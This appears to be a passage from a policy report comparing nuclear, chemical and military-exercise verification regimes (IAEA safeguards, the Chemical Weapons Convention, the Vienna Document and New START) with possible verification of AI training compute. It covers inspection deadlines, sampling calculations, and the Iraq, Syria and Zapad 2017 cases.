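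One objection to giving the modified code much credit is that it did not expose any of the secret plants. Intelligence agencies found Natanz, and other governments knew enough about Fordow to supply details of its design before inspectors arrived. Hibbs notes that the IAEA had not identified any undeclared nuclear activity in Iran before outsiders revealed the extent of the enrichment programme. A state determined to hide a plant can also ignore an early deadline. The deadline did not reliably deter Iran, which may have started designing Fordow while it still accepted the modified code.

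The objection is right that declarations alone will not reveal a hidden site. But intelligence could not by itself establish that Iran had broken a rule. After Natanz came to light, Iran's obligation to declare it by a particular date was disputed. After Fordow was discovered, the modified code let the Agency report within about two months that Iran's silence was inconsistent with its obligations, without relying on any foreign government's date. This was probably useful because many states distrusted American claims about secret weapons after the invasion of Iraq.

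An early deadline also carries a risk for the state that obeys it, because declaring a plant reveals its location. Iran said it built Fordow because of the danger of attack, though Ford doubted this because work at the site began in 2002, possibly before Natanz became public. The IAEA counts seven declared facilities holding nuclear material among those affected by the strikes of June 2025. Secrecy would not necessarily have protected them, since foreign governments had found out about Natanz without Iran telling them. Still, a state that expects its enemies to bomb whatever it declares has a strong reason to wait until the last lawful day, which under the original code comes when the plant is almost ready.

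## How nuclear inspectors set deadlines for detection

The IAEA decides how often to inspect a declared nuclear plant by estimating how long the state would need to turn the plant's material into weapon parts. It tries to inspect often enough to notice missing material before the parts could be finished.

### From conversion time to an inspection schedule

The Agency measures losses against the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). Both figures allow for material lost in manufacturing. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which matches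 the estimate of ten weapons.

Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn a given material into the metal components of a weapon. The Agency makes the worst-case assumption that the state has already built the necessary workshops, tested the process and made all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon.

The timeliness goal is the IAEA's target for how soon it should detect a loss. The goals in the table come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. The other figures are the same in both editions.

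| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as unirradiated oxides, other compounds or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

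Unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium need the most frequent checks because a state can shape them into weapon parts without further enrichment or a reactor. A state would first have to chemically separate the plutonium in spent fuel from highly radioactive waste, and it would have to enrich low-enriched uranium further. Under these goals, inspectors check a store of separated plutonium twelve times as often as a store of low-enriched uranium.

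Under the 2001 glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time, but each goal is at or above the top of the conversion-time range. For plutonium metal, the goal is three to four times the conversion time. The Agency may accept longer goals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material. It now draws up a separate inspection plan for each state, based on factors such as the state's nuclear industry and record of cooperation, so actual intervals can differ from those in the table.

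Inspectors rarely measure everything in a store. They choose a detection probability, the chance that they will notice a loss if there is one, and calculate how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the loss, and D is the smallest number of items a state would have to empty to obtain the amount in question. Suppose a store contains 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, so a state would have to empty four to obtain 8 kg. Inspectors must check 44 randomly chosen cans to have a 90% chance of detecting the loss, 16 for a 50% chance, and six for a 20% chance. These three probabilities are the Agency's usual high, medium and low levels. The formula assumes that measuring an empty can always reveals that it is empty. Finding a can with only a little missing takes more precise measurements.

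### Reports and physical checks

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement sends the International Atomic Energy Agency regular accounts of its nuclear material.

| Report | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All nuclear material covered by the agreement | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect |
| Inventory change report | Material received, shipped, produced or lost | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or the state established it |
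| Material balance report | Opening stock, changes and closing stock, with an itemised list | 30 days after the operator counts the stock |
| Special report | Losses above a set limit, or unexpected changes to containment | No number of days in the glossary |
| Notice of export | Planned shipments above a minimum amount | Normally two weeks before the operator prepares the material for shipping |

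Apart from the export notice, these reports describe past events. A shipment on 1 March need not be reported until 30 April, by which time a state could have turned plutonium oxide into weapon parts. Some operators therefore also send details of their operations to a secure electronic mailbox, in some cases every day. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice and check the plant against what the operator recently reported.

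At the plant, inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports, count items, weigh containers and take samples. They also calculate the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If the operator measures 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. In a store of sealed cans, any difference needs an explanation. In a plant that handles liquids or powders, inspectors expect some difference because no measurement is exact. For plutonium reprocessing, the glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1%. In a plant that processes 1,000 kg between stock counts, that is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity (8 kg), so accounting alone would be a poor way to detect the loss of that quantity.

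Seals and cameras help fill this gap. A seal shows whether anybody has opened a container since the last visit, and electronic seals record each opening. Cameras cover the periods when no inspector is present, and some systems send their data to the Agency remotely. Inspectors use broken seals to decide which containers to measure again, but a broken seal does not prove that anything is missing, since a worker may have damaged it by accident.

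### A loss on the day after an inspection

Suppose inspectors check the store of 100 cans on 1 March and find nothing wrong. On 2 March, the state secretly empties four cans of plutonium oxide. Converting the oxide into weapon parts takes one to three weeks, so the parts are ready between 9 and 23 March. The next inspection, on 1 April, is nine to 23 days too late. The inspectors also have a 10% chance of missing the loss, in which case their next opportunity to detect it is in May.

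If the cans held metal, the parts would be ready by 12 March at the latest. With low-enriched uranium, which is checked once a year, the parts could be ready from early June, but the next inspection would not be due until the following March. In each case, a monthly or annual inspection can meet the timeliness goal and still come after the conversion.

These dates are less alarming than they look, because few states are likely to have every workshop ready and tested. A camera or electronic seal that sends data remotely could also alert the Agency long before April. The Agency can also make its visits unpredictable. If inspectors had a one-in-30 chance of arriving on any given day, they would still come about once a month, but the state could no longer choose a safe date. The chance of an inspection would be 21% within a week of the removal and 51% within three weeks.

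Finding the loss only starts the official process. The Agency usually has 60 days after an inspection to send the state a formal statement of the results, and that statement is preliminary.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

More frequent visits would have done little to expose Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, because inspectors mostly visited declared plants and much of the programme was elsewhere. They could request a "special inspection" at another site, but Hibbs explains that the Agency largely avoided doing so because it seemed confrontational.

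Iraq also took advantage of reporting rules that did not require routine declarations of the earliest stages of uranium processing. It carried out many of its secret activities in places that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Inspectors could therefore have verified all the material Iraq had declared without learning about the programme.

Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. He finds that the older safeguards system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

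### What the Additional Protocol added

The Additional Protocol, the Agency's main response, requires states that adopt it alongside their safeguards agreements to declare much more than nuclear material, including fuel-cycle research, the buildings at nuclear sites, and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment. The first declaration is due 180 days after the protocol takes effect. Annual updates covering the previous calendar year are due by 15 May, and export reports are due 60 days after each quarter.

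These deadlines are generous. If a state puts up a new building at a nuclear site in January 2025, it may not have to include it in an annual update until 15 May 2026, about 16 months later. The protocol makes up for this by letting inspectors visit many more places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for an inspection or a design check. They can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared nuclear material. The state can ask to protect commercial secrets or sensitive designs, as long as the inspectors can still do their work.

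Inspectors are not allowed to use this access to check every statement routinely. They visit selected places or request access to resolve a question or inconsistency, so they still need a reason, such as foreign intelligence, to look at an undeclared site.

Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006. In the summer of 2004 alone, inspectors used it to visit six locations linked to work on centrifuges, lasers, plutonium and other undisclosed activities. But Hibbs attributes the period's most startling discoveries to Iran's admissions that it had deceived the Agency.

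Baker finds no known major failure of the system in states with both agreements in force. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under the system, and a successful violation might still be secret.

### How far the comparison with training compute goes

A training run takes time, as does converting nuclear material into weapon components, so an authority could try to set inspection intervals the way the IAEA does. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a run passes 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so a monthly check would be about right. On a million chips, it takes three days. The IAEA's conversion times did not change between the 2001 and 2022 editions of its glossary, whereas the capacity of the largest AI site has been doubling every seven months. An authority that copied the IAEA's method would have to revise its schedule almost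 every year.

A system for verifying training compute would also have to count something different from what nuclear inspectors count. A store holds less plutonium after a state removes some, but a developer that uses its chips for an undeclared run still has all of them afterwards. Counting chips can therefore reveal that somebody has moved them, but not what they were used to compute.

Chip-hours are a closer equivalent to nuclear material, because a developer cannot use the same hour on the same chip twice. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s takes about 69 million. If inspectors could account for all but 1% of the cluster's time, the remainder would be enough for only about 10²⁴ FLOP. A 1% error would therefore matter less than at a reprocessing plant, where it can hide a significant quantity. On a million chips, however,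 the unexplained 1% would be enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Inspectors who doubt a figure for plutonium can also weigh the material again, but they cannot remeasure past chip-hours, so the authority would need records that the developer could not alter.

Late detection also has worse consequences when the product is software. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can put it back under seal, but a developer can copy a model's weights, and inspectors would struggle to establish that no copy remained. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and argues that no single country's restrictions are likely to contain such models.

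AI also has no natural equivalent of the significant quantity. The IAEA's 8 kg is approximate, but it rests on the physics of plutonium, which does not change. Lawmakers chose the AI thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and better algorithms steadily change what a developer can achieve with either amount. Some dangerous changes to a model need so little compute that no threshold on training compute could sensibly cover them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20.

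Researchers who have compared the two fields in detail are more hopeful about individual methods than about copying the IAEA as a whole. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) notes that policymakers and experts have often dismissed an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable, but she assesses 24 of the Agency's tools individually. She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission. She gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating and itemised hardware inventories a low one, since the inventories would need a central body with the power to demand them.

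These ratings mostly measure how easy a tool would be to introduce, and only partly how much it would reveal. Pilz and colleagues found that public sources miss most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the easiest tool to introduce would miss it too. The inventories would be far more useful for finding missing chips.

Gomes argues for an international body similar, but not identical, to the IAEA, supported by security features in the chips. Baker also concentrates on checks built into chips, and concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those states managed in nuclear arms control. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, which were at least as sensitive as data centres. His rough calculations suggest that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear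 ones, or less. But this depends on inspection methods that protect developers' secrets, and engineers still had to develop those methods when he wrote. He also warns that governments might accept less intrusion for AI because they consider it a less urgent threat.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen quickly, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. This is sensible as long as the first version does not cover only what developers have declared, which was the mistake made in Iraq. Undeclared chips are already a practical problem. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At an illustrative $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Running in one cluster at 40% utilisation, they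 would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months.

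## Yearly forecasts and reports under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets companies make and use many of the same chemicals for peaceful purposes. Governments declare these companies' plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check the declarations. Governments have declared thousands of sites, and the owners have legitimate secrets, such as production methods, to keep from competitors. AI developers are in much the same position, so the convention is probably a closer precedent for them than nuclear safeguards.

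### Lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals

The convention lists the chemicals it controls in three schedules, which OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have used, or could easily use, as weapons and that have few peaceful uses. One is ricin, a poison also used in medical research. Schedule 2 chemicals can serve as weapons or ingredients for them, but have several commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes as well as mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals also have military uses, but industry uses them widely. For example, manufacturers use phosgene, once a chemical weapon, to make polyurethane plastics.

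OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets the yearly amounts above which a government must declare a plant and inspectors may routinely visit it.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine, any amount for work on protection against chemical weapons | The same amounts |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
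| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Convention sets higher declaration thresholds for less dangerous chemicals. A small amount of a Schedule 1 chemical can do great harm and few companies need any, so a low threshold places little burden on industry. Phosgene is used to make plastics, so a 1 kg threshold for it would require declarations from a large number of factories and give inspectors more than they could use. No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

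The 2023 US executive order on AI similarly set a much lower threshold for biological models than for others. Extending this to a full set of schedules for AI would be hard because developers often can't tell before training how dangerous a model will be, whereas a chemical company knows which chemical it will make.

### The calendar

Governments declare existing plants within 30 days of the convention taking effect in their country. After that, they follow a yearly calendar, which is stricter for Schedule 1.

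| Event | Schedule 1 | Schedules 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| New facility | At least 180 days before it starts operating | No separate notice |
| Forecast of next year's activities | At least 90 days before the year begins (3 October) | At least 60 days before (2 November) |
| Activity added after the forecast | No short-notice option | At least five days before it begins |
| Transfer to another country | At least 30 days before, from both governments | No advance notice, but yearly totals for each country |
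| Report on the past year | Within 90 days of the year's end (31 March) | Within 90 days (31 March) |

For other organic chemicals, governments only update a list of plants once a year, without a forecast.

The OPCW uses the 180 days to agree inspection procedures with the government, which must happen before a new Schedule 1 facility can start work. At a country's main Schedule 1 facility, inspectors also check that no reaction vessel holds more than 100 litres, which limits how much the facility could make. Neither the American nor the European AI rule includes a similar waiting period.

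The five-day notice covers activities planned after the yearly forecast is filed. With only a yearly forecast, an AI developer could start and finish a training run between filings without declaring it in advance. Under the five-day rule, a developer that decided on 16 April to train a model could not begin until 21 April. Under the quarterly filing proposed in the United States, it could begin at once and declare the run 90 days later.

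### Two years at one plant

Suppose a new plant makes a Schedule 2 chemical used as an ingredient in inks. Its government must declare production above one tonne, and inspectors may check production above ten tonnes. The plant sends its figures to the government, which passes them to the OPCW by the dates below.

| Deadline | Declaration | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | 12 tonnes, from April to June |
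| 15 September 2025 | Extra batch starting on 20 September | 4 tonnes |
| 2 November 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | 12 tonnes, from April to June |
| 31 March 2026 | Report on 2025 | 16 tonnes |
| 31 March 2027 | Report on 2026 | 3 tonnes |

The report on 2025 matches the forecast plus the extra batch. The report on 2026 is nine tonnes short of the forecast. The plant may have lost a customer, or it may have made all 12 tonnes and hidden nine. Inspectors can check the plant's records of raw materials and sales for evidence of which happened.

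The forecast also gives the months of production, so inspectors could have visited in May 2026 to see whether the plant was running. If they had found it idle, the low figure would be much easier to believe. The later report discourages careless forecasts, because a company that always forecast the most it could make, to keep its options open, would have to explain the gap between forecast and output every spring.

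If the plant stopped production at the end of 2026, the government would have to keep declaring it for three more years. A company therefore can't end the declarations by pausing production for a year.

The forecast and the report come from the same company, which weakens the comparison between them. The two compute estimates that Erben and colleagues would require from AI developers have the same weakness. A plant that forecast three tonnes, made 12 and reported three would pass the comparison. Trade figures provide a partly independent check, because each government declares how much of a chemical it imported from and exported to every other country. If one government reports sending eight tonnes to a neighbour that reports receiving two, at least one of the figures is wrong.

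The comparison is also much rougher for Schedule 3, where governments report production in broad ranges such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A plant could make almost five times as much as planned and still report the same range. The ranges hide commercially useful detail from both competitors and inspectors.

### Routine and challenge inspections

Routine inspections mainly check that declarations are correct. In its guidance for British companies, the UK's energy department, DESNZ, says that inspectors verify the country's declarations at first hand, and that the visits are meant to build confidence and deter violations. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors compare production with the declared amounts, take samples to look for undeclared chemicals, and check that nothing has gone to a forbidden use. They give at least 48 hours' notice and can stay up to four days.

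Some plants are rarely inspected. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals combined, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight inspections a year, so the average site would wait more than 12 years for a visit. In a country with 1,000 sites, the average wait would be 50 years. Inspectors must also give five days' notice, so if a country declares an additional Schedule 3 activity as late as the rules allow, they can arrive no earlier than the day the activity begins.

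These visits would miss an undeclared plant, so the convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one member state asks the OPCW to inspect any place in another. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It can't refuse, but three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection they consider frivolous or abusive. A challenge inspection happens only if another government suspects a violation and is willing to share the information behind its suspicion.

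Inspectors should have access to a declared industrial plant within about 27 hours of reaching the country. At an undeclared site, the government can take up to 108 hours while it negotiates the boundary and the terms of access, so the longer delay applies where early access would probably be most valuable. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

### Protecting business secrets

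Under the convention's "managed access" rules, a state undergoing a challenge inspection can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and remove papers from offices. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn what else the samples contain. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

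Other rules protect confidential information. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs, and inspectors may not record unrelated things they happen to see. The most sensitive plans can stay locked up at the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave, and the head of the OPCW can discipline anyone who leaks information.

These protections are incomplete. Member governments routinely receive one another's declarations, so a company also has to rely on foreign officials to keep its figures secret. If an OPCW employee leaks something, the organisation is not liable. Still, the rules show that inspectors can check an industry without learning everything about it. An AI version of the limited chemical test would be especially useful, but engineers would first have to develop a way to determine the size of a training run without exposing the model's weights.

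### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria is the best-known case of a state adding to its declaration late, and it shows what can happen when a first declaration is false. The case concerns weapons, which governments declare separately from civilian plants, so it is not evidence of how well the yearly calendar works.

In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the convention on 14 September under Western pressure and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country in 2014 to be destroyed. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that President Bashar al-Assad's government named 26 locations, but that the OPCW says it has reason to believe there were another 100.

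That year the OPCW formed a Declaration Assessment Team to question Syria about gaps and contradictions in its declaration. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly, but its answers often left the questions unresolved. In 2023 the OPCW concluded that it still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete because of unresolved problems, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. By then OPCW investigators had found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine. In 2021 member states suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country.

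Progress became much faster after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, with the new government's help, OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In June, Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July. In August it verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes as the first such effort since 2014. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* notes that the bombs were unfilled. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that in early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

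The declaration was still incomplete in September 2026. The OPCW had raised 26 issues since 2014, and Defence24 counts seven of them as resolved. The other 19 may involve substantial quantities of chemicals and munitions.

### Was the system working or was Syria exploiting it?

Article IV of the convention requires a state to report any chemical weapons it discovers after its first declaration. This is reasonable, since a new government may find weapons that its predecessor hid. On a favourable reading, Syria's amendments show the rule working. Syria's first declaration led to the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave inspectors a document to check for contradictions. The list of open issues stayed on record for a decade, available to any government willing to help resolve them.

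Defence24 is harsher, arguing that the 2013 declaration reduced international pressure on Assad while part of his programme remained outside international oversight. A government that has hidden part of its programme can claim to have just discovered something it always knew about, and admit only what inspectors can already prove. Each amendment to its declaration then looks like cooperation and starts another round of questions. Member states took eight years to suspend Syria's voting rights, and government forces used chemical weapons in the meantime.

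The harsher view seems right for the years under Assad. Inspectors noticed fairly early that the declaration was wrong, but they could not make the government correct it, and it took a war to change this. The additions of June 2026 are different because they came within weeks of the May finds, from a government that had opened the sites and had little reason to protect Assad's secrets.

A shorter deadline would hardly have helped. The convention gives a new member only 30 days to declare its weapons, and Assad's government submitted a declaration in 2013. Any weapons it had then but left out were declared more than 12 years late, by the new government. Assad's government could leave weapons out because inspectors had no quick way to find what was missing, and because amending the declaration later had few consequences for it.

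## Advance notice of military exercises and missile movements

A training run is an event with a start and an end, unlike a nuclear or chemical plant, which is still there after its government declares it. Governments have experience announcing other events of this kind. European states announce large military exercises under the Vienna Document, and the United States and Russia announced movements of nuclear missiles under the New START treaty. The missile notices were much easier to check, even though they often came days after the movement and the exercise notices came weeks ahead.

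### Forty-two days' notice

The Vienna Document is a set of political commitments among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, the United States and nearly every European country. It is meant to keep governments from mistaking an exercise for an attack or from disguising an attack as an exercise. The current version dates from 2011.

A state must give 42 days' written notice of a land exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. If the exercise involves at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the state must also invite observers from the other members. The thresholds apply to forces that train together as a single activity under a single operational command. For example, two brigades of 6,000 that train side by side under one commander count as an exercise of 12,000, which the state must announce, but it doesn't have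 to announce them if they train under separate commanders for separate purposes.

Exercises that a state calls without warning its own troops are exempt from advance notice. Armies use them to test how fast units can mobilise, and a public notice six weeks earlier would spoil the test. The state has to notify the other states only when the troops begin the exercise, and it has to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

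The exception depends on whether the troops know about the exercise in advance, so a general staff could prepare one for a year without telling them and still not have to give advance notice. NATO (2017) reports that Russia began holding very large "snap" exercises after a 2013 presidential decree. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, counted 24 by November 2017, and some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops. NATO also accuses Russia of using one to mask troop movements at the start of the Ukraine crisis.

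Even with this exception, the Vienna Document is stricter about sudden events than the quarterly filing proposed for AI in the United States, because it requires notice as soon as the event starts. But an AI rule that copied the exception would need to define "unplanned" by what the company's managers knew. Otherwise, managers could keep a training run off the calendar by telling their engineers about it late.

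### The 12,700 troops of Zapad 2017

Russia and Belarus held the exercise Zapad ("West") from 14 to 20 September 2017. According to Belarus.by's *Some 10,200 military personnel to participate in Zapad 2017 in Belarus* (2017), OSCE members were informed on 2 August, 43 days before the start. The notice came a day earlier than required, and the dispute was entirely about its contents.

The two governments announced 12,700 troops, 10,200 in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. Belarus had to give notice because more than 9,000 troops were on its territory. Russia gave no notice of its own, saying that too few troops were exercising on Russian soil. The total was 300 short of the 13,000 that would have required observers, and the 250 tanks they announced were also below the limit.

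Few outsiders believed the total, but their own figures varied widely. Ukraine's defence ministry estimated 230,000 to 240,000, and Germany's defence minister expected 100,000 (The Globe Post, 2017). In October, NATO contended that there had been nearly 100,000 (Nordwall, 2017, *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*). By December, NATO's review of the exercise cited 60,000 to 70,000, of whom about 12,000 were in Belarus.

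Even NATO's figure for Belarus is below 13,000, so the duty to invite observers depended on whether the troops training in Russia that week were part of the same exercise.

Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, disputed the alliance's claim and objected to how its members counted. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* noted before the exercise that Russia was holding related exercises that were not technically part of Zapad. This defence has some merit, because large armies train in several places at once and the Vienna Document's thresholds concern land exercises. NATO described a single strategic exercise that also included naval battles in the Pacific, missile launches and railway repairs, so a total on that basis could far exceed the number of troops that Russia had to count.

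However, the commander of the Russian army, General Oleg Salyukov, told the news agency TASS afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise", which had taken place on many ranges. This is probably the best evidence against the official figure, because it comes from the Russian side and describes a single exercise. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* calls the German figure of 100,000 massively exaggerated but the Russian claim to have stayed below 13,000 certainly false. That seems the most plausible reading, since only 300 more soldiers would have put the exercise over the threshold. RUSI's *RDS Special*, an early analysis from a British defence institute, more cautiously described a possible violation.

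Observers could have settled much of this by counting troops, but they had a right to attend only if more than 13,000 were taking part. Other states therefore lacked the best means of finding out whether Russia had crossed that threshold. They could have asked to inspect an area at short notice, but a state has to accept only three such inspections a year. Russia invited foreign military attachés to a visitors' day near St Petersburg, which NATO considered a poor substitute because Russia controlled what the attachés saw.

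According to NATO, Moscow argued after the exercise that the highest estimates had been wrong and that Western concerns were therefore wildly exaggerated. A state that withholds a reliable number can thus benefit from others' bad guesses, even when they are right to doubt the official number.

### Several small exercises or one large one

The sizes Russia announced for its main annual exercises followed a pattern. The figures below come from NATO, which describes the Central and Eastern military districts as outside the area the Vienna Document covers.

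| Exercise | Military district | Inside the area? | Troops announced | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2013 | Western | Yes | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | Eastern | No | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | Central | No | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | Southern | Yes | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | Western | Yes | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

Russia announced between 11,920 and 12,700 troops where the rules applied, and about eight times as many where they did not. NATO concludes that Russia divides its western and southern exercises into pieces small enough to avoid the requirements. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017) likewise calls the refusal to admit that several exercises belong to one plan a standard Russian trick. It reports that Russia later gave a figure of 222,000 for Kavkaz 2016. That is almost twice NATO's estimate, so the true size remains unclear even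 for an exercise that Russia evidently understated.

A government might also respond to a threshold by holding a smaller exercise, which would be harmless and arguably what the rule was meant to achieve. The announced figures alone don't show whether an exercise was small or part of a large one split under several names, so the outside estimates matter despite their poor quality.

Any threshold creates this temptation, because the duty begins all at once. The 13,000th soldier brings foreign officers to the whole exercise, while a second set of orders with a different name on it costs very little. To keep every part below the threshold, a state needs:

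number of parts > total size ÷ threshold

A state would have to split an exercise of 50,000 troops into at least six parts to keep each one below the notification threshold of 9,000. If the threshold were 5,000, it would need 11 parts and would find it harder to pretend that 11 simultaneous exercises were unrelated. Lowering the threshold therefore helps, but a state could still misdescribe its exercises.

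When the OSCE reissued the document in November 2011, Germany, Spain, Austria and Britain supported lower thresholds, according to statements annexed to the OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2011). Germany and Britain also wanted to formalise the existing voluntary practice of giving notice of exercises below the threshold. The members had not agreed on either proposal. The Netherlands opposed neither, but warned that shrinking budgets would make costly new measures hard to carry out. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes a resolution before the Assembly the following June that again called for lower thresholds, but the figures of 9,000 and 13,000 were still in force for Zapad 2017.

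A rule for when to count separate activities as one would address the problem more directly. The Vienna Document's test of a single command is reasonable in principle but hard to verify, because outsiders can rarely see who commands whom. A rule for AI would be easier to verify because the stages of a divided training run still have to contribute to the same model.

### One missile from factory to inspection

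New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), the two sides monitored these limits by keeping a database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons, notifying each other of changes, inspecting each other's bases and watching from satellites.

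Each side updated the whole database every six months. Between updates, it had to report most changes within five days and announce a new solid-fuelled missile at least 48 hours before the missile left the factory. The notification form, which NTI reproduces, has fields for the location, the date of the change, the new total and the unique identifying number on each missile involved.

Suppose Russia builds a missile and sends it to a base that already has 27. The dates in this example are invented but follow the treaty's deadlines.

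| Date | What happens | What the United States can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Six-monthly data | 27 missiles at the base, each with an identifier |
| 8 April | Notice that a missile will leave the factory on 10 April | Whether satellites see it leave |
| 20 April | The missile enters service at the base | – |
| 25 April | Last day for the notice of the change | The identifier, the base and the new total of 28 |
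| 12 June | American inspectors visit | The missiles present and the warheads on one of them |
| 1 September | Six-monthly data | Whether the total is still 28 |

In June, the American team lands in Russia at short notice and only then names the base it will inspect. The base must then stop moving missiles. Its commander tells the inspectors how many missiles it has and how many warheads each carries. The inspectors choose the new missile, and the crew opens its front section, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design. If the commander has declared four warheads and the inspectors count five, the declaration is false. If they find a missile whose identifier is missing from the database, Russia has broken the rules even if its national total is below the limit.

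The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* gives the yearly quota as ten inspections of this kind (Type One) and eight (Type Two) at sites with only non-deployed systems. The earlier START I treaty allowed 28 short-notice inspections. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that each Type One visit combined a data check with a warhead count, which used to take two visits. If each Type One visit is counted as two, the 18 inspections are equivalent to the earlier 28.

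Ten warhead counts a year sounds few for a force of several hundred missiles. If a state secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors chose at random, the chance of finding at least one in a year would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The chance of detecting cheating over three years would be about 96%. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, the yearly chance would fall to about 10%, but the state would also gain much less by cheating.

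The inspections worked this well because the inspectors arrived with a list. The notices also made satellite pictures easier to interpret. A picture of a missile on the road to the base on 20 April would have raised questions without the notice of 8 April. The Federation of American Scientists explains in its analysis of START I that notices were meant to help each side understand the activities its satellites detected and prepare inspections.

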